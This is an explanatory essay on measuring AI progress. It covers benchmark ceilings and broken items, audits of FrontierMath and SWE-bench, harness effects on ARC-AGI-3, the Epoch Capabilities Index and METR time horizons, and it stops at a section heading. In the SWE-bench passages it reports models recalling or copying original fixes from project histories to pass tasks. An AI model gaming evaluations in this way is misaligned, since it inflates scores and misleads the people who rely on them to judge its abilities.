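A model that guesses at random can still score above zero on some benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would get 25% on average. Guessing doesn't work on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

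The highest attainable score can also be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for some questions, or the question leaves out something the solver needs, even a perfect model loses those marks. Write *s* for the score, *g* for the guessing floor and *c* for the ceiling. The model has covered (*s* − *g*)/(*c* − *g*) of the available range, and its corrected log-odds are

ln [(*s* − *g*)/(*c* − *s*)]

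Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are broken, guessing is useless, and a model's score rises from 90% to 94%. Without a correction for the broken questions, its odds of a correct answer rise from 9:1 to about 16:1, a gain of 0.55 in log-odds. But the highest achievable score is 95%, so its odds on the answerable questions rise from 90:5, or 18:1, to 94:1. That is a gain of 1.65 in log-odds, about three times the uncorrected gain.

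Guessing has a similar effect near the floor. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds before correcting for guessing and 1.25 after.

These corrections depend on the estimate of how many questions are broken, and near the ceiling a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. If 4% of questions are broken, the formula gives 1.14 for the rise from 90% to 94%. If 5.5% are broken, it gives 2.24. If 6% are broken, the model has reached the ceiling and the formula gives infinity.

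Small benchmarks make this worse. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, now has 41 private problems. Solving 21 of them instead of 20 raises the log-odds by 0.10, but solving 40 instead of 39 raises them by 0.72, so one lucky answer near the ceiling can look like months of progress.

### The last unsolved questions

Models tend to solve the easier questions first, so broken questions make up a growing share of what is left. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are broken and a model fails all of them, broken questions are a tenth of its failures when it scores 50%, half when it scores 90%, and five-sixths when it scores 94%.

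Other unsolved questions are flawed rather than hard. In one programming task, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. A correct solution that gave the function any other name would have failed.

One way to investigate the unsolved problems is to run the models many times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of FrontierMath. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Two runs together solved 35%. They would have solved about half if GPT-5 had an independent 29% chance on every problem, so it was mostly solving the same problems again. Epoch also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

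Across all runs of all models, AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch guessed that further attempts would raise this figure to less than 70%. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the models of October 2025 probably could not solve about 20%.

Repeated runs can show that a failure isn't bad luck, but they can't distinguish a problem that is too hard from one that contains an error. The 10% allowance for errors was far too small. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If 70% of the problems were within reach and a third were faulty, there may have been no sound problems that were too hard.

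Someone has to read the questions to check whether they or their answer keys are wrong. A good place to start is with questions to which several models give the same wrong answer, since the question or the key may be at fault. For example, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a public problem that was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the problem as worded. Right answers can also be suspicious, because a model that solves an impossible task probably had access to the solution.

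### What three audits found

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. The best score later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI considered this slow and wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

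OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't part of the described task.

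The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may also have faults. If models always failed the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. Measured against that ceiling, the gain over the six months of slow progress is 1.25 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 when measured against 100%.

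Models sometimes solve faulty benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or descriptions from memory for some tasks. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Because faulty tasks lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, readers can't separate the two effects from the score alone.

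OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

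The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and models fail all of them, scores should not exceed about 70%. Some faults make tasks easier, which partly explains the higher score. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Another 24.7% is broken in other ways, which would still limit scores to about 75%. So models must also have passed some tasks whose requirements they had no fair way to know, by guessing well or by finding the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

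FrontierMath had the highest error rate of the three. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

| Benchmark | Auditor and date | What the auditor examined | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of those examined, at least 16.4% of the benchmark |
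| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 public tasks by automated filter, then 286 closely | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) of the benchmark |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Full set of 350 problems | 42% of the benchmark |

Earlier checks of FrontierMath had missed most of these errors. Epoch AI had sent a random subsample for second reviews and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Random sampling is the right design, but it can't reveal mistakes that reviewers don't notice. AI assistance seems to be why the later check found more, and OpenAI likewise found that better models make faults easier to detect. If so, we may often learn where a benchmark's ceiling is only after models have come close to it, and we will then need to revise our estimates of the rate of progress near the ceiling.

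The revision of FrontierMath raised scores but left the models' rankings broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores from before and after the revision still can't go on the same trend line unless somebody reruns the old models on the corrected problems, as Epoch has done for some models.

### How long a benchmark lasts

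Epoch puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath was near the fast end of that range. Its 50 problems, some of which could take experts weeks, were complete on 30 June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro held the record within months, with 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, a little over 14 months after the benchmark's launch, OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

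The rise from 38% to 98% compares scores from before and after the June 2026 revision, which corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If all 19 were unanswerable, the highest possible score before the revision was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 61% of the answerable problems. On that assumption, about 23 of the 60 points came from repairs to the benchmark.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and got exclusive access to many of its problems, which is another reason for caution. Epoch withholds some problems from OpenAI, so scores on the two sets can be compared. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it gives no sign that access helped.

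Another way to measure how long a benchmark lasts is the time until its successor is released. The ARC Prize foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, in March 2025 and released ARC-AGI-3 only a year later. Replacement is a less precise sign than a near-perfect score that a benchmark has stopped being useful, because designers can start on a new version while the old one still separates models.

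A short lifetime is some evidence of fast progress. Models went from failing nearly all the Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in little more than a year, and those problems were hard for specialists. But a benchmark's lifetime depends on the range of difficulty it covers as well as on how fast models improve, and nobody has measured that range. A modest improvement takes models from the floor to the ceiling if all the questions are about equally hard, but covers only a fraction of the range if they run from school exercises to research. Shorter lifetimes would be evidence of faster progress only if successive benchmarks covered equally wide ranges of difficulty.

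The score at launch matters as well. Going from 5% to 95% is a gain of 5.9 in log-odds, and going from 50% to 95% is half that. A designer who wants a long-lived benchmark can simply start with questions that no current model can answer, although the benchmark then says nothing until models leave the floor. (The tasks used to measure time horizons have a ceiling too, and Epoch's index tries to get around the problem by joining old benchmarks to new ones.)

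A field can still have hard problems left after one of its benchmarks is saturated. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, even though it was near the ceiling of another mathematics benchmark. The new benchmark may also saturate soon. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, though it counts any solution, whether by a human or a machine.

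### The effect of the test set-up

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on Mock AIME without extended thinking and 78% with it, according to Epoch's data. GPT-5 gained four points on FrontierMath when Epoch let it use ten times as much text.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules the player has to work out, and it scores a model by how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

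The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest part.

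The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. Comparing like with like gives these figures:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 6.7 |

The difference in log-odds nearly doubles between the rows, mostly because 99.9% is close to the ceiling. On this scale, a change of 1.3 points near the ceiling counts for more than the distance from 7.8% to 50%.

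GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from a few months earlier, scored that 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra at max effort scored 54.9 points higher on the same harness, a gain of 3.0 in log-odds. Changing only the harness raised Astra's score by 35.9 points, or 3.7 in log-odds. The change of harness therefore had an effect comparable to the change of model, though smaller in points and larger in log-odds.

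Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so presented the sum of the two effects as progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

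OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which allows companies to be compared on equal terms. It now reports both scores and labels each one.

Either harness can be used to measure a rate of progress if the tester uses the same one throughout. The Standard harness measures how models improve under fixed conditions, though it may understate the gains of models trained to rely on other memory tools. The Provider Adapter harness measures how the whole product improves, including the software around the model. The closest available comparison of Sol and Astra with those tools is 38.3% against 98.6%, a gain of about 60 points or 4.7 in log-odds. This comparison is rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize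 doesn't publish.

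## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Models soon score near the maximum on each benchmark, so no single benchmark can measure AI progress over several years. An index can cover a longer period by linking early and recent models through those released in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links models this way using about 40 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the research, and some of its staff took part.

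### Item response theory

School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. They often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

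If every question has the same discrimination, this is the Elo formula in different units, and one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. If discrimination varies between questions, so does the factor. For example, it is 2.7 on a question with *a* = 1 and 7.4 on a question with *a* = 2.

Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks:

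score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they run from easy to very hard, so it gives an estimate of their range of difficulty.

The study uses whole benchmarks rather than single questions because many publishers release only the overall score. This let it include more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier studies that applied item response theory to language models.

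### Joining two tests

Suppose we have an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easy one at 0. Three models have taken one or both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – | 0.99 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 2.94 |
| C | – | 73% | 4.93 |

The capabilities follow in four steps:

1. Model A's 73% on the easy test is 0.99 in log-odds. Since the test's difficulty is 0, A's capability is 0.99.
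2. Model B's 95% on the same test is 2.94 in log-odds, so its capability is 2.94.
3. Model B scores 27% on the hard test, or −0.99 in log-odds. The hard test must therefore be 0.99 units above B, at 3.94.
4. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 0.99 units above that test, at 4.93.

Models A and C have no test in common, but the formula still places them about 3.9 units apart. It also predicts their missing scores, 5% for model A on the hard test and 99.3% for model C on the easy one.

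The distance between A and C depends entirely on model B, and one of B's two scores is near the ceiling. If B had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the distance would be 4.5 units. If B scored 95% but 3% of the easy test's questions were broken, the distance would be 4.7 after correcting for the lower ceiling. A real index has many linking models, so errors like these partly cancel out, but not if every linking model is near the ceiling of the same faulty benchmark.

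### Fitting 1,324 scores

The data in Ho and colleagues' paper include 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing, and the average model has about seven. The paper excludes models with three scores or fewer because they do little to link the benchmarks. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, or 255 numbers in all.

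No choice of those numbers reproduces every score exactly, so a computer searches for the values that fit best. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts the scores, and adds up the squared errors. To this total it adds a small penalty for large values, which discourages extreme estimates where data are scarce. It then adjusts the numbers until the total stops falling. The calculation takes a few seconds.

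Because the errors are in percentage points, scores near 0% or 100% have little influence on the result. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving a model up by 0.1 units raises its predicted score by 2.5 points from 50%, but by only half a point from 95%. The fit therefore places each model mainly by the benchmarks where its score is middling. This is better than comparing raw log-odds, which exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%.

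The scores alone can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, because the differences between them don't change. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate.

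The scale's zero is arbitrary, like 0°C, so although GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, GPT-5 is not necessarily 66% more capable.

### Half a unit a year

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units. Ho and colleagues suggest using it as a yardstick, since many people have worked with both models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini at high reasoning effort is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

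To get a rate, they fitted a straight line through the models from 2023 onwards that set a new record on release. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 1.9 years, but it took 2.4, partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead on release that it held the record for almost a year.

The interval allows for scatter around the line, but not for the choice of data. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46), which barely overlaps with the main result. Some of this difference may be real, because the index rose more slowly before 2024 than after. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less, and no small group of them is responsible for the trend. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the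 rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

A rate in units per year also lets us express differences between companies as time. The ten best models in the paper are within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress.

### The public index

The ECI applies the same approach to a growing collection of results. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit in the paper worth about 24 points. The ECI values below come from a table of models that Epoch AI had released data for up to August 2026:

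| Model | Release | Capability in the 2025 paper | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | – | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
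| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 came out ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12.5 points higher, which is about half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in a third of the time. Claude Fable 5's gain equals roughly 15 points a year, or 0.63 of the paper's units, which is within the interval that Ho and colleagues gave in 2025 but near the top.

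Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index in November 2026. That month Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian model, to better justify its estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between AI models. The separate intervals in the table don't show whether Claude Fable 5 is really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction.

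Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but they can be large compared with a few months of progress. An early edition of the index listed o3 at 144, at both medium and high reasoning effort, and the later table lists it at 147. Since GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, the gap between the two models shrank from nearly six points to about three. They came out less than four months apart, so the implied yearly rate of progress fell from about 19 points to about 10. Trends over several years are much less sensitive to these shifts than claims about a single release.

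### Are the intervals real?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. This is still a strong claim, because it would make the ECI an interval scale, so we could tell from a change in slope whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

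The difficulty is that the intervals come from the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, in which the score rises in exact proportion to capability until it reaches 100%, and is 0% for any model below the benchmark's range. Here is how the three models from the worked example compare on the two curves, with all slopes again set to 1:

| | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
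| Step from A to B | 1.95 | 0.22 |
| Step from B to C | 1.99 | 0.46 |
| Predicted score of A on the hard test | 5% | 5% |
| Predicted score of C on the easy test | 99.3% | 100% |

If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady under the logistic curve but doubled in speed under the clipped line. Running the two missing tests would hardly help us choose between the curves, because they predict almost the same results.

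The real data don't settle the choice between the logistic curve and the clipped line either, because the two predict scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The logistic curve accounted for 86% of the variation and the clipped line for 87%, and both were typically off by just under ten percentage points. Ho and colleagues compared the curves by fit and gave no yearly rate for the clipped line.

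The disagreement is probably much smaller with 38 benchmarks than with two. When benchmarks of many difficulties overlap, most models score in the middle range on some of them, where the two curves have nearly the same shape. The choice of curve is therefore unlikely to change the whole trend from a straight line to a sharply accelerating one, but it could easily change the relative size of two neighbouring steps.

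Both curves also depend on the stronger assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once we shift and stretch it. Without this assumption, we could square every model's capability and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. We would predict exactly the same scores, but steady progress would now look like acceleration.

There is good reason to doubt that all benchmarks' curves have the same shape. If half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −2 and the other half +2, each with a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 gains 0.45 in log-odds, while a model that rises from 3 to 4 gains 0.90. No single slope can describe both gains. A benchmark that mixes school exercises with research problems could behave like this, and so could one with many broken questions, since its curve levels off below 100%.

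Schools have the same problem when they measure how much pupils learn each year. Seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds can't usefully sit the same mathematics paper, so test designers give neighbouring years some questions in common and use these to link the papers in a chain. The results of this process, called vertical scaling, can depend on the statistical method. One method may show pupils learning less each year as they get older, while another applied to the same answers shows steady growth. The subject also changes from arithmetic to algebra, much as AI benchmarks have moved from common-sense questions to research mathematics and long programming tasks. A one-unit gain therefore represents different skills at the bottom and top of the scale, even though the statistical model counts the two gains as equal.

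Unlike schools, AI researchers can give an old model a new test at any time. This has limited use because the old model will usually score near zero, and researchers can learn little from such a score about how far the model's ability falls below the level the test measures.

Some conclusions don't require equal intervals. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the ECI when it came out in July 2026. The first model to pass that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March 2026, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier. That lag stays the same however the scale is stretched, as long as the models stay in the same order. It is still uncertain because the scores are measured imprecisely, and Kimi K3's 90% interval is consistent with a lag of about three to seven months.

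### New benchmarks with few good scores

A benchmark that nearly every model fails provides very little information for the fit. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 2% on a new benchmark, or −3.9 in log-odds. The benchmark's difficulty is 4.55 if its slope is 2, but 3.25 if its slope is 6. The score is consistent with both difficulties, which differ by 1.3 units, or more than two years of progress at the average rate.

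Ho and colleagues think that, for this reason, their method probably somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and they report much wider uncertainty for them. Their finding that some benchmarks are still far beyond the best models is therefore weaker than it looks. The estimates should improve once models begin to score well, because there will then be enough data to distinguish a steep slope from a shallow one.

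The effect of a new benchmark on the measured rate of progress is harder to predict. While every model scores near zero, the benchmark hardly changes any model's estimated capability. When the first few models start to do well, their estimates depend partly on the benchmark's difficulty, which is still poorly known. These are the frontier models, so the most recent part of the trend line is the most likely to need revision.

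### Which benchmarks, and how much each one counts

Every score has the same weight in the fit, whatever the size of the benchmark. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath Tier 4 has a few dozen problems, but each contributes one score per model. Splitting MMLU into two similar tests of 8,000 questions each would double its weight without adding any new information about the models.

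Ho and colleagues raise this objection and propose collecting results on individual questions, as ordinary item response theory does. That would make the split harmless, but MMLU would then have over 300 times as many entries as Tier 4. Most of the MMLU questions would be too easy to affect the estimates for the newest models, though they could dominate the estimates for older ones. Ho and colleagues also point out that anyone can rerun the fit with different benchmarks or weights.

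The larger question is what the benchmarks represent as a group. Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It compares the index with an IQ test, which also summarises performance on many tasks in one number. The two are alike in some other ways. Neither has a true zero, and AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on different kinds of mental tests. In Ho and colleagues' data, the single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

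The ECI and IQ tests get their intervals differently. IQ tests traditionally rank people within a population and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. There is no such population of AI models, so the ECI gets its intervals from an assumed link between capability and benchmark scores, and sets its scale by assigning scores to two chosen models. The ECI also has much less complete data, because most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, whereas thousands of people may take the same IQ test.

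A single number also leaves out a lot about individual models. In the early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a smaller model scores of about 136. On the competition mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME, Claude scored 22% and the distilled model scored 51%. Other differences follow company lines. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so adding coding benchmarks would raise Claude models in the index even if no model had changed. Other work on the same data also finds a second dimension that follows company lines.

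The 100 random subsets of benchmarks show that the rate doesn't depend on a few particular tests, but they don't resolve this objection. All the subsets come from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If AI improved faster in those fields than in others, every subset would tend to show the faster rate.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. Because the calculation aligns each index with the general one, the indexes show which models are relatively strong in a field, but we can't use them to tell whether AI as a whole is more advanced in one field than in another.

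Companies can also inflate the index by training for particular benchmarks or reporting only their best results. To limit selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues checked for inflation by comparing benchmarks that at least one major AI company had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because a comparison of about 20 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect and a company can train for a benchmark without publishing its score.

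The test set-up is another source of error. Scores from outside sources often come from different harnesses, and Ho and colleagues use the highest score when a model has several on the same benchmark. If harnesses improve over time, the index counts the improvement as a gain in model capability.

Even an accurate summary of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a trial of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result doesn't contradict the index, because no ECI value corresponds to that standard, but it makes the index harder to use for predicting when a model will meet the standard.

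### GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 to GPT-5

Many users found GPT-5 less of an advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The index gives the opposite result. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, they got these values:

| Model | Capability | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 1.01 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 2.61 | 0.99 |

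The second step is about 1.6 times as large as the first. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, so users were already used to much of the improvement when GPT-5 arrived. The estimates for early models are also unreliable because few benchmark results exist for them. When Epoch AI later extended the ECI back to December 2021, it also warned that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

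The size of the first step also depends on which model represents GPT-3. The text-davinci-001 model is a version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 would probably score lower, which would make the step larger.

Users may also have been judging the models on different tasks from those in the index. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on Mock AIME, and that gain counts for a lot in an index with many mathematics benchmarks, but people who mostly want help with letters and recipes would hardly notice it. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was easier for them to notice, because GPT-3 often failed at everyday requests that GPT-4 could handle.

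This last explanation supports using the index as a summary of benchmark results, but it weakens the idea that equal gains are equally impressive. If users' impressions are a fair test, and better data on GPT-3 wouldn't reverse the comparison, then equal gains over this range aren't equally impressive. If users' impressions aren't a fair test, it is hard to say what "impressive" means beyond a higher predicted score on the benchmarks in the index.

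## Task length measured in human working time

A score of 160 on the Epoch index means little to someone who doesn't know how other models score. METR, a research non-profit, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike the index, working time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one horizon is twice as long as another.

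### Timing people, then testing models

The original suite had 170 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

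Kwa and colleagues hired software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task with successful attempts of one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

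Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, the run has to reach a level that represents human performance. The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Epoch index's, but task difficulty comes from how long people take instead of from the models' results.

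Suppose a model's curve passes through 50% at two hours and 80% at 24 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.86, which determines the rest of the curve. The last column shows the same curve after the horizon doubles:

| Task length | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 64% |
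| 4 hours | 36% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 36% |

Doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success by about 1.8 at every task length, so its probability of success on any given task less than doubles.

An AI with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

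The 80% horizons in the original paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days, compared with 207). In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's human time, its success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, perhaps because tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, which makes the average success rate fall more gradually with length.

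Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, listed the method's limits in a January 2026 METR note. He warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves at very long tasks, its curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall. A 99% horizon can't be measured yet. Measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and if 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

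### From four minutes to a working week

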